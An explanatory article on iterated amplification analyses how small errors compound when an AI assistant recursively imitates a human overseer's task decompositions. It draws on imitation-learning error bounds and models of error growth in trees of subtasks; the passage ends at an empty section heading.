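# Compounding errors when an assistant recursively imitates human task decompositions

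## How an assistant learns to break up tasks by imitating a person

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on tasks that are too big for a person to do or judge. A person demonstrates how to split such a task into smaller ones and how to combine the results into an answer. A model learns to imitate those demonstrations, and copies of the model then take on the smaller tasks. The imitation is never quite exact, and a big task may need thousands of imitated steps, so the final answer depends heavily on how small errors carry through those steps.

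Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), while at the AI company OpenAI. Training needs a signal that marks some outputs as better than others, and nobody can directly supply one for work like setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) names two assumptions that would get around this problem. The first is that a person who cannot do the whole task can still identify its smaller components. For example, defending a set of servers and routers involves considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The second is that a person can do the very small pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*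 (2026) still describes the method as building a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones.

### One task, two levels down

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a city deciding which of two public transit designs is better, because the usual ways of training a model work badly on this question. Human snap judgments may be far from optimal, and real outcomes are known only after about ten years. So a person, the *overseer*, splits the question into three: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each.

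None of these questions can be answered at a glance, so each is split again. The cost question splits into questions about construction, maintenance over the years, non-monetary drawbacks such as disruption or land use, and how to weigh present costs against future ones. The usefulness question splits into questions about whose needs each design serves, how many people will ride, and how long they will wait. The construction question is then divided into two tasks, finding comparable projects and estimating how this one differs from them.

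Once the smaller questions are answered, the overseer has to combine the construction, maintenance and other figures into a single assessment of cost, then weigh cost against usefulness and risk. This takes value judgments as well as arithmetic. Christiano and colleagues hope that a model will learn the overseer's values from how the overseer combines answers, without anyone writing those values down.

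Every question in this example is a *command*, a task that a person gives the assistant or that the assistant gives a copy of itself. A *decomposition step* is one act of splitting a command or combining results into an answer. A top-level command and all the commands that arise from it form a *call tree*, with branching factor b (commands per split), depth d (levels of splitting) and N commands in total. If every command splits into three, two levels of splitting give 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 commands, and seven levels give 3,280.

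How much of a task the overseer sees at once is a design choice that affects how hard the overseer is to imitate. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, contrasts two versions. A high-bandwidth overseer gets between 15 minutes and a day per command and reads as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer handles only tiny inputs from a fixed set of perhaps a hundred million, about the number of two-word phrases in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. In principle, one could record the person's response to every input in that set and use the table in the person's place, with no imitation error. But breaking tasks into such small pieces produces a much larger tree of subtasks.

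### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the overseer H and the assistant X. H and several copies of X form a composite system, Amplify(H, X), in which H writes subcommands, X answers them, and H decides the final answer. To save the person's time, a second model, H′, learns to imitate H's decomposition steps and replaces H most of the time. H′ only has to learn how to split tasks and combine answers, which should take far fewer demonstrations than learning to do whole tasks.

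Training consists of four processes that run in parallel:

1. The system draws a command Q from a distribution D, and H answers it with X's help. H writes a subcommand Q₁, X returns an answer A₁, and this repeats a fixed number of times, k, before H gives a final answer A. The system stores the whole transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. H′ trains on these transcripts. Its job is to predict what H wrote: each subcommand, and the final answer.
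3. The system draws more commands from D, and Amplify(H′, X) answers them without the person. Only the command and the final answer go into storage this time.
4. X trains by supervised learning on those pairs, so that it comes to produce A from Q in a single call.

At first X answers at random and is no help, so H can answer only what a person can answer unaided. X learns to copy those simple answers. From then on H gets something usable back from a split, and can give slightly better answers to slightly larger commands, which X learns to copy in turn. Because X keeps changing, so do the answers that H has to react to, and H′ needs fresh demonstrations throughout. (In the 2018 experiments a hand-coded algorithm played the part of H on five toy problems, so they contain no human decompositions.)

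For each training example, H′ splits one command once and X answers the pieces directly, so the loop never runs a full call tree. H′ would split the city's question into its three subcommands, and X would have to answer "which design costs less in total?" in a single step, using what it had learned in earlier rounds from splits of similar questions.

### Running the tree, or distilling it

A model that has learned to split and combine can also run the whole tree each time somebody asks a question. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) uses multiplication to compare this method, called *amplification*, with training the model to give the same answer without splitting, called *distillation*. In amplification, the model works out 384 × 19 by splitting it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, splitting those into 300 × 10, 300 × 9,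 80 × 19 and 4 × 19, and continuing down to products it can answer directly. In distillation, the model trains on the results of such splits, level by level, until it can answer 384 × 19 in one call.

In a May 2018 talk, Ought, a non-profit that studied how far people can break reasoning into small pieces, argued that distillation is needed to keep the amount of computation manageable. If the number of steps grows exponentially with depth, automating 90 percent of the human steps still leaves an exponential number, so something has to replace entire subtrees. Evans and colleagues say the replacement will probably be imperfect. A small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single call, even when trained on correct answers, and in general no single call can reproduce an exponentially large tree. They suggest letting the system fall back on the slower, amplified process in selected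 cases.

Errors also spread differently in the two setups. When the full tree runs, a mistake spreads only within one top-level answer. A wrong figure for maintenance spoils the cost comparison, which may spoil the verdict. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges this risk but notes that there is partial protection, because a subtask passes only its result upward and errors in the discarded working cannot mislead the calls above or beside it. In distillation, errors can also spread from one training round to the next, because X learns from answers that Amplify(H′, X) assembled from X's own earlier answers, with no answer key to check them against. A mistaken belief about maintenance costs can therefore end up in the training data for every larger question that involves maintenance.

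Both uses still appear in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), whose systems run their calls at answer time and include a small model trained on a larger model's decompositions.

### Where error enters

A *wrong split* produces subcommands that would not lead to a good answer even if each got a perfect reply. If the cost question is split into only construction and disruption, no later step will add maintenance. A split can also fail because of its wording. "Estimate maintenance" is useless to a copy of the model that isn't told which design the parent command was about.

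In a *wrong combination*, the answers to the subtasks are good but the model combines them badly. It might add thirty years of maintenance to this year's construction bill without adjusting for time, or trade off riders' interests in a way the overseer would reject. Wrong answers to tasks at the bottom of the tree, which have no subtasks, also belong in this category. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes a decomposing model as having just two operations, "Decompose" and "Respond", where a response may draw on the results of several subtasks or none.

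The remaining source of error is a *distilled answer that differs from its target*. H′ may split the task and combine the answers correctly, and Amplify(H′, X) may recommend one transit design for good reasons, but X, answering in one call, recommends the other. Running the full tree avoids this kind of error but adds more splits and combinations that can go wrong.

The *per-step error*, ε, is the probability that the assistant's step differs from any acceptable step by the overseer. Most commands can be split in many reasonable ways, so a model that picks a different good split has made no error. Faithfully copying an overseer's bad habit does not count as an error either. A comment under Saunders's post distinguishes choosing a good training target from hitting it, and ε measures only failures to hit it.

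Ought considered an imitator that abstains when its confidence is low and hands difficult commands back to a person. Such a model has to estimate its own reliability very accurately, because even a fairly low rate of misplaced confidence could set off a series of inappropriate steps.

### Three distributions of commands

An error rate is an average over commands, so it means little unless the reader knows which commands were included. A hypothetical model might get 1% of steps wrong on commands its designers chose and 10% wrong on commands it wrote itself.

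The designer's distribution is the D in the training loop. Christiano and colleagues require it to cover both the questions people care about and every subquestion that arises in answering them. In their toy problems, they could arrange this by hand. One problem is to find where an item ends up after k applications of a permutation, for k from 2 to 63, and the decomposition roughly halves k at each level. If k were uniform, the values 2 and 3, which all the larger cases depend on, would make up about 3 percent of the practice. The researchers instead chose the number of binary digits in k first, which raised that share to a fifth. No such trick is available for transit planning, because nobody can list in advance which subquestions about tram depots will arise. Christiano and colleagues leave the construction of a suitable D to the system's designer.

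The overseer's distribution consists of the commands that would arise if H did the splitting and combining at every level of the tree. It is a natural standard of comparison, but sampling from it requires a person at every node. Wu and colleagues ruled that out for book summaries because it was too expensive.

The *induced command distribution* is the distribution of commands the assistant meets when the model does the decomposing. Wu and colleagues ran into it in practice with a system that cut a book into passages by a fixed rule, summarized each passage, then summarized batches of summaries, up to a summary of the whole book. Although the splitting did not depend on the model, the inputs above the bottom level did, since they were its own summaries. After each round of training, the new model wrote somewhat different summaries and so faced inputs unlike those it had trained on. The mismatch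 was worse later in the book and especially higher in the tree of summaries. The team did not measure it systematically, but they generally found that more training on the bottom level improved the ratings one level up.

The 2018 training loop only partly covers the induced distribution. H sees real answers from the current X, so the demonstrations show how a person reacts to X's wrong answers. But H writes all the subcommands in those transcripts, so H never has to continue after a poor subcommand from H′, or split a command that H′ has worded badly unless D happens to include a similar one.

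### The same problem in imitation learning

Robotics researchers met a version of this difficulty long before anyone tried to imitate task decomposition, and most of the theory comes from them. Their simplest method is *behavior cloning*, which is supervised learning from a fixed set of demonstrations, without asking the demonstrator anything further. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) summarizes it as collecting demonstrations, choosing a model and a measure of error, and adjusting the model until the error is small. Behavior cloning suits skills that are easier to show than to specify. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup, and splitting a vague question sensibly is arguably another.

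*Covariate shift* is a difference between the inputs a model trained on and the inputs it meets in use. It is a bigger problem here because the learner helps to create its own inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner's predictions affect what it observes next, which breaks the usual statistical assumption that training and test cases are independent draws from one source. A learning driver who drifts toward the edge of the road sees a view that a good driver's demonstrations never included, and is more likely to err again. Similarly, a badly worded subcommand in a call tree gives the assistant an input unlike those in its demonstrations, which makes another error more likely.

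*Interactive imitation* tries to fix this by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations that the learner reached by itself. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the demonstrator as answering the question "Do I agree with the learner's action?" The standard version, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), adds the demonstrator's corrections to the training data and retrains the learner. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that fix software, with a stronger model as the demonstrator. The learner and demonstrator each take some of the turns, and the demonstrator supplies the label for every turn, including the learner's. For an assistant that decomposes tasks, the equivalent is to show the overseer a command that the assistant wrote and ask how the overseer would split it.

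Anyone who wants to build such an assistant faces two questions. The first is how fast the chance of a wrong answer at the top of the call tree grows with the tree's size and depth, for a given per-step error. The second is whether having the overseer give demonstrations on commands the model itself produces eliminates this growth or leaves some of it.

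## Error bounds for imitation from a fixed set of demonstrations

Most of the theory on how errors grow starts from a single chain of T steps, which is simpler than a call tree. Each action in the chain affects what the learner sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from behavior cloning can grow with the square of T. That was the standard view until Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the length of the task does not matter. Both results are correct, but they hold different things fixed.

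### Where the square comes from

In the 2010 setting the demonstrator follows a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The learner's error ε is the chance that its action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the T steps and over the states the demonstrator visits. Any difference counts, even a harmless one, so this ε is a little stricter than the per-step error of a decomposing assistant. The learner's expected total cost is then at most the demonstrator's plus T²ε. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, the proof takes four steps:

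1. Start the learner and the demonstrator in the same state, and let chance events turn out the same way for both. As long as the learner picks the demonstrator's actions, the two pass through identical states.
2. Write ε₁, …, ε_T for the chance of disagreement at each step of the demonstrator's path. These average ε, so they add up to Tε. The chance that the learner first departs from the path at step t is at most ε_t.
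3. Assume the worst after a departure: the learner pays the full cost of 1 at every step from then on, where the demonstrator would have paid nothing. A departure at step t costs at most T − t + 1, which is never more than T.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T, which cannot exceed T × Tε = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the sum in step 4 is only 5.05. The sum reaches 10 only if all the errors come at the very beginning.

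Janson's (2024) Harvard lecture slides, *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, give an example of that, with rewards in place of costs. The demonstrator starts in state s₀, moves to s₁ and stays there, earning 1 per step, or 99 in all. The learner copies this perfectly except in s₀, where it takes the wrong action with probability Tε = 0.1. The wrong action leads to s₂, where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the task. The demonstrator would have acted differently in s₂ but never went there, so the demonstrations don't show what to do there. Averaged over a hundred steps, the learner's error on the demonstrator's states is 0.1/100 = 0.001, as required. Its expected loss of reward is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9.

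Evenly spread errors can do comparable damage. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each output in a sequence from the previous one. In training the previous output is always correct, but in use the learner has only its own prediction. An error makes the following outputs wrong until another error reverses it. For a sequence of length T = 100 and an error rate of ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes is about 4.7, compared with 0.1 for a learner that always receives the correct previous output.

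### One score at the end

A loss of 10 at an error rate of one in a thousand is less severe than it sounds, because the maximum possible loss is 100. One factor of T in T²ε comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other comes only from the number of steps at which loss can occur.

Suppose instead that there are no losses at individual steps and the task ends with a single score between 0 and 1. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof are unchanged. In step 3, a departure now lowers the score by at most 1, whenever it happens, so the expected loss is at most ε₁ + … + ε_T = Tε. This bound is 0.1 in the running example. Janson's learner, scored only on whether it finishes in s₁, loses exactly this much.

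People would usually judge a decomposing assistant by its final output. The city cares whether the recommendation is right, not how many steps the assistant spends on a mistaken estimate of tram maintenance. So Tε is the relevant bound. With the same ε, it reaches 1 at T = 1,000 and rules nothing out. (If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 63 percent.) Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 at that length would require an ε of 0.0001, and the practical question is how many more demonstrations that takes.

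### Counting whole demonstrations

Foster and colleagues analyzed behavior cloning with *log loss*, the usual loss for training language models. Training picks the policy that gives the highest total log-probability to the demonstrator's actions. The probability of a *trajectory*, the complete sequence of states and actions, is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for what follows each action. The environment's probabilities are the same for every candidate policy, so the policy that training picks also makes the complete demonstrations most likely. Standard results about maximum likelihood therefore apply to whole trajectories.

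Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the main theorem compactly. Take n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

D is the *Hellinger distance* between the distributions of the learner's and the demonstrator's trajectories. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and largest when they do not overlap. The formula does not contain T.

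Let q be the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator at least once in a trajectory. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, D² lies between q and 2q.

If the candidate policies are deterministic too, a short argument explains why the bound does not depend on trajectory length. A candidate that departs from the demonstrator in a fraction q of trajectories contradicts each new demonstration with probability q, so it matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). With a million candidates and about 185 demonstrations, there is less than a 1 percent chance that any candidate with q of 0.1 or more matches them all. The number of steps in each demonstration doesn't matter, because q counts a trajectory as a departure if the candidate differs from the demonstrator at any step.

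To get from trajectories to losses, let R be the most that can be at stake in one task. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, give the conversion that Foster and colleagues proved: up to constants, the loss is at most R·D² for a deterministic demonstrator and about R·D for one who acts partly at random. Combined with the bound on D², this gives two rates:

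| Demonstrator | Loss after n demonstrations, up to constants | With a cost at every step (R = T) | With one final score (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | R log\|Π\| / n | grows linearly with T | independent of T |
| Partly random | R √(log\|Π\| / n) | grows linearly with T | independent of T |

The loss bound shrinks more slowly with the number of demonstrations when the demonstrator is random. With a million candidates and a 1 percent chance of failure, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 takes roughly 3,700 demonstrations, and halving that bound takes four times as many. Cao and Xie (2026) note in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that Foster and colleagues showed this slower rate is unavoidable if the demonstrator may be suboptimal.

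The error bound does not depend on T only if the amount at stake does not grow with T and the demonstrator is *realizable*, meaning that some candidate policy matches it exactly. Training must also use log loss, since square loss and simple counts of disagreements have a worse dependence on T even for realizable demonstrators.

log|Π| must also not grow with T. If the learner can follow a separate rule at every step, log|Π| is proportional to T, and when every step can add to the loss, the loss again grows as T²/n. Cao and Xie cite that rate as tight for policies stored as lookup tables. A network that uses the same weights at every step avoids the problem, at least formally. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) counts two policies as different only if they can be told apart within the length of the task. Longer tasks can only increase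 that count. It never exceeds |Π|, so the theorem still holds, but a short task may need fewer demonstrations than the theorem requires, and lengthening the task shrinks that difference.

### Why the two results agree

The 2010 result bounds the damage a fixed ε can do. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, so ε can shrink as T grows.

The error measure q is always between ε and Tε. If the learner's mistakes bunch together, so that it gets every step wrong in a few trajectories and none wrong in the rest, q equals ε. If the mistakes are spread out, with one in each trajectory that goes wrong, q equals Tε. With a cost at every step, the loss is at most Tq, which is Tε in the first case and T²ε in the second.

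Older analyses bounded ε and then multiplied by T². Because steps within one demonstration can depend heavily on each other, n demonstrations guarantee only that ε is around log|Π|/n, which gives a loss bound of T² log|Π|/n. But ε is that large only if the mistakes cluster, and the factor T² is needed only if they are spread out. These two worst cases cannot occur at once, and bounding q directly avoids combining them, which saves a factor of T. In Janson's example, q is 0.1 and the loss is 9.9, which is within both T²ε and Tq.

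The theorem also assumes that training finds the maximum-likelihood policy. In practice, training updates a network on random batches of data and stops near that policy. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) examines cloned policies that become unstable because of this training noise, even without distribution shift. Good statistical guarantees therefore don't ensure that a particular saved model behaves well over a long run.

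### A demonstrator the model cannot represent

Realizability often fails in robotics, where a person may see things the robot's sensors miss or move in ways its arm cannot. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that such a learner cannot avoid some mistakes and needs to interact with its environment. The same difficulty arises when a small language model imitates a much more capable one.

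Rohatgi and colleagues studied how much worse the candidate chosen by log loss then performs than the best one available. In their examples, one candidate matches the demonstrator closely, but training picks another whose D² is larger by a factor proportional to T, and adding demonstrations doesn't fix this. Differences in score scale with D, so they grow with the square root of T. Leaving constants aside, if the best candidate falls short of the demonstrator by 1 percent, the trained one could fall short by 10 percent at T = 100 and by 100 percent at T = 10,000.

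Part of the trouble is that log loss gives an infinitely bad score to a candidate that assigns probability zero to a single action in the demonstrations, even if it is right everywhere else. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator's probability for an action is never more than W times a candidate's, the factor is at most about T log W/δ, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. They remove the δ by training several models on separate parts of the data and using the rest to choose among them. They can also remove W if the demonstrator's probabilities are available, which is realistic when the demonstrator is another model but not when it is a person.

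The factor of T is harder to remove. The demonstrations contain enough information in principle to reduce it to a constant. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, does this by comparing candidate policies on whole trajectories, with a penalty that cannot become infinite. But it requires searching for the policy that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that methods which add up a separate loss for each step cannot in general do better than a factor proportional to T, even with complete knowledge of the demonstrator. This limit applies to some interactive methods too.

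They acknowledge a weakness in that last proof. In its example, the best candidate's D² is 2^(−T), so small that multiplying it by T hardly matters. Their examples for ordinary log loss do not rely on such a tiny gap and are more worrying for a language model.

### A demonstrator who slips

Demonstrations can be flawed even when the model can represent the demonstrator. Sriraman and colleagues consider a demonstrator who at each step acts as intended with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution. They ask how many demonstrations a learner needs to do as well as this demonstrator would without the slips.

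Once η exceeds roughly 1/T, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with T, even if the learner knows how often slips occur and what they look like. The number grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)^T, the inverse of the chance that a demonstration contains no slip. With η at 1 percent, 37 percent of hundred-step demonstrations contain no slip, compared with about 1 in 23,000 thousand-step demonstrations. Asking the same unreliable demonstrator about states the learner has reached reduces the requirement to a polynomial in T.

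This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' theorem, because cloning still reproduces the demonstrator's observed behavior, including mistakes. Whether that is good enough depends on the task. If any mistake ruins the result, a perfect copy of someone who makes one mistake per hundred steps on average fails at 63 percent of hundred-step tasks.

### Continuous actions

In robot control, an action may be a number, such as a steering angle, and a learner will almost never produce exactly the demonstrator's number. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that guarantees based on exact agreement then give no useful bound. After n exact samples, a learner can estimate a smooth function to within about 1/n and still have no chance of matching it exactly at a new point, so its ε is 1 however accurate it is.

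A learner whose actions are close to the demonstrator's in ordinary distance can still perform badly in use. The central theorem of *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* considers a smooth, deterministic demonstrator in a system where the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast. Even under these seemingly ideal conditions, learners restricted to similarly simple policies can have a loss in use at least 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the demonstrator's states, up to a constant and a ceiling. That multiplier is about 130 at T = 100 and more than two million at T = 300.

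The proof uses two systems, each stable both when left alone and under its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's policy destabilizes the other system, and the learner has too little data to tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either demonstrator. If the systems may be unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from fixed demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth.

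Several techniques help in the stable case, including more varied demonstrations, policies with a richer kind of randomness, and *action chunking*, in which the robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out without looking again. Chunking seems to help because the policy predicts from past states. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that a policy that still chooses an action at every step, but bases it on a past state, reduces compounding by the same amount. This casts doubt on many researchers' explanation that chunking helps by shortening the task, since the robot makes fewer decisions.

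Another approach is to round the actions to a finite set of values. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can grow exponentially. Cao and Xie found that it grows only polynomially if the system damps disturbances and the probabilities of the demonstrator's rounded actions change little between nearby states. More data doesn't remove the rounding error, because the error comes from restricting the robot to a finite set of actions.

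### A language model that imitates a person's decompositions

The difficulty with continuous actions doesn't apply to language models, because their outputs are tokens from a finite set. They also train with log loss, use the same weights at every step, and are normally judged on a final answer. An assistant that imitates an overseer therefore fits Foster and colleagues' theorem well in these respects.

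Realizability is more doubtful. An overseer who once worked on a tram project may draw on that memory when splitting the question about costs, and again when combining the answers three levels down. Each copy of the assistant receives only its own command. If none of the commands mention the memory, the copies cannot reproduce the connection it creates between the overseer's choices, however large the model is. When the model trains on tokens, the T in Rohatgi and colleagues' results counts tokens, so even a single split written in a hundred words involves more than a hundred steps.

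People may also split the same question differently on different days, which leads to the slower rate for random demonstrators even if every split is good. They make slips too, and over a thousand steps, a slip rate of 1 percent is far above the level at which Sriraman and colleagues' exponential result begins to apply.

The biggest mismatch is in what counts as a demonstration. In Foster and colleagues' theorem, n counts complete trajectories in which the demonstrator chooses every action. For a call tree, this would require a person at every node, whereas Christiano and colleagues' overseer demonstrates single commands from the designer's distribution. These demonstrations can make ε small on that distribution, but they bound the chance of an error somewhere in a full tree only by ε times the number of steps, and only if the designer's commands resemble those that would arise with the overseer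 in charge throughout.

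## How errors add up in a tree of subtasks

A call tree has two possible advantages over a chain of the same length. A mistake in one branch need not affect calls in other branches, and a call that combines three answers may still reach the right conclusion when one of them is wrong. The calculations below, which are original and deliberately simple, estimate how much each advantage helps. In all of them, every command splits into b = 3 smaller ones, through d = 8 levels, which makes 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 6,561 = 9,841 calls. Each call has the same chance ε of making a mistake of its own, whether it splits, combines or answers directly.

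### When every call has to be right

Suppose each of the N subtasks in a tree has an independent chance ε of error, and any one error ruins the final answer. The chance of success is then (1 − ε)^N. In a tree of about 9,840 subtasks, that is about 37 percent when ε = 0.0001 and about 1 in 19,000 when ε = 0.001. A 90 percent chance of success requires an ε of roughly 1 in 93,000.

Depth affects the chance of success only through N, which grows exponentially with depth. At ε = 0.0001, a ninth level of splitting raises N to 29,524 calls and cuts the chance of success from 37 to 5 percent. To keep it at 37 percent, ε would have to fall by a factor of three for each added level.

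Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove a similar formula for tasks done in a sequence of steps. If each step has at least a 1 − α chance of being right when all the earlier ones are right, then all N steps are right with probability at least (1 − α)^N. The steps need not be independent, and the formula also applies to a tree if one lists the calls in the order they finish. It gives only a lower bound on the chance of a right answer, because a later step may repair an earlier mistake.

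The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the same expression in 2022 to argue that language models that write one token at a time must fail on long outputs. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable. In a call tree, the assumption that errors are unrecoverable is the more doubtful of the two, because the assistant has a chance to recover each time it combines several answers.

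The safe way to build a large system from unreliable parts is to make each part so reliable that the chances of failure add up to very little. Ben-David, Göös and colleagues call this the natural approach for randomized algorithms in *When Is Amplification Necessary for Composition in Randomized Query Complexity?* ("Amplification" means raising a subroutine's chance of success.) For the example tree, this approach requires an ε far below 1/9,841. Whether an assistant needs an error rate that low depends on how far its mistakes spread and how many of them do harm.

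### How far a wrong split reaches

In the T²ε bound for a chain, one factor of T came from the steps that follow a mistake. In a chain of 9,841 steps, a mistake can affect the step where it occurs and every later one. Adding up the steps that could be affected for each possible position of the mistake gives 48,427,561.

In a tree, a wrong split gives bad inputs only to the calls below it, provided that each call receives only its own command. A wrong split at the top affects all 9,841 calls, but two thirds of the calls are at the bottom, with nothing below them. A call k levels down belongs to k + 1 subtrees, its own and one for each call above it, so the sizes of all the subtrees add up to 1×1 + 3×2 + 9×3 + … + 6,561×9 = 83,653. The figure for the chain is 579 times as large. In general, the sum for a tree with N calls and depth d is at most N(d + 1), so it grows like the number of calls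 times the depth, while the chain's grows like N².

With ε = 0.001, and even if every mistake is a wrong split, about 0.75 percent of the commands in the tree descend from a mistake, compared with about 90 percent of the steps in a chain with as many steps as the tree has commands. So the induced command distribution can stay close to the overseer's in a tree even when it would drift far from it in a chain.

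Mistakes also affect the calls above them, because each of those calls uses the wrong answer or something built on it. The average call in the example has 7.5 calls above it and 7.5 below it. Counting both directions, plus the call itself, brings the sum to 157,465, still about 300 times smaller than for the chain. However, the top call is above all the others, so any mistake in the tree can affect the final answer.

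These figures assume that each call writes all its subcommands at once. But Christiano and colleagues' overseer sees each answer before writing the next subcommand, and the models in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* also wait for each call's result before continuing. A wrong estimate of tram construction costs might then prompt a pointless question about financing, which adds a whole subtree of its own. In the worst case, each mistake affects everything that comes after it, and the sum is again 48,427,561, as in the chain.

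The calls also must not share memory. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) fed false information to teams of language-model agents answering questions based on several Wikipedia articles. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents with access to the shared input received the same false information, and by about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it. Part of this difference arises because more agents got the false information, so the experiment measures the benefit of isolation only loosely.

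Separate contexts may also keep ε itself from rising. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) models how a language model's error rate changes as text from earlier steps builds up in its context. Under the paper's assumptions, when the model chooses between the right token and one wrong token, the error rate climbs toward one half, the same as chance. The rate stays constant if each step has a clean context.

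Finally, the tree needs a limit on the number of calls. If a call at the bottom splits its command instead of answering, and its descendants do the same for eight more levels, the tree gains 9,840 calls and doubles in size. If each call that should answer instead splits in three with probability p, the expected number of extra calls is finite only when p is below 1/3. Small models do get stuck like this. In one test in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026), a model with 2 billion parameters had to write out an expression as a nested data structure, and it kept nesting until it hit a limit on depth or length. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* also limited the number of iterations in its experiments, since a model that keeps calling itself may never return an answer.

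### When a wrong answer does no harm

Let s be the chance that one wrong answer from a subtask makes its parent's answer wrong too. A wrong answer doesn't always have this effect. For example, if the maintenance estimate is off by 10 percent but one transit design costs twice as much as the other, the comparison of total costs is still correct.

Write e(h) for the chance that a call with h levels below it returns a wrong answer. At the bottom, e(0) = ε. A call one level higher can go wrong through its own mistake, with chance ε, or through any of its b subtasks, each with chance s·e(h). Adding these up gives

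e(h+1) = ε + s·b·e(h).

The solution is ε multiplied by 1 + sb + (sb)² + … + (sb)^h. If sb is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − sb), no matter how deep the tree is. If sb is above 1, each level multiplies the error by roughly sb. With three subtasks per command, the threshold is s = 1/3. At that value, the error rises by ε per level and reaches 9ε at the top of the example tree.

| s | sb (b = 3) | Error at the top, 8 levels | Error at the top, 16 levels |
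|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.47ε | 2.50ε |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 74.9ε | 1,969ε |
| 1 | 3 | 9,841ε | 64,570,081ε |

With ε = 0.001, a tree of eight levels gives a wrong answer about 0.25 percent of the time at s = 0.2 and about 7.5 percent of the time at s = 0.5. These figures overstate the error somewhat because they add the chances together. If mistakes in different branches are independent, the 7.5 percent falls to 7.0 percent. At s = 1 the formula gives Nε, the expected number of mistakes, which gives no useful bound on the chance of a wrong answer once it exceeds 1. The exact chance for independent mistakes is then 1 − (1 − ε)^N, as in the calculation where every call has to be right.

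A smaller ε helps much less above the threshold than below it. At s = 0.2, a tenfold reduction in ε cuts the error tenfold at any depth. At s = 0.5, it allows only five or six more levels before the error returns to its old level. As the tree gets deeper, the error at s = 0.5 with independent mistakes approaches about 76 percent, even for a tiny ε.

Several published models have a threshold of this kind. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a line of agents, each reading the previous agent's output, in which a fixed share of the error carries over at each step. This is the recurrence with b = 1, and the error settles down if the share is below 1. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) extends this to arbitrary networks of agents, where error growth depends on how readily agents adopt and drop errors and on how they are connected. *FoE* (2026) describes reasoning traces in which each error produces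 a certain average number of further errors. An older example is the Boolean network, a set of connected on/off units. *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* (2026) explains that small disturbances die out in some of these networks and spread through the whole system in others.

Yu and colleagues tested whether such local measurements can predict the behavior of a whole system. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these responses along the workflow. This method ranked experimental conditions by susceptibility in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 for three models, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that skipped the intermediate agents. It was only slightly better than the simpler method at predicting the size of the susceptibility, with an average error of 0.22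 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. These results give some support for using s to estimate a tree's reliability, though more for ranking designs than for forecasting an error rate.

### Which tasks absorb errors

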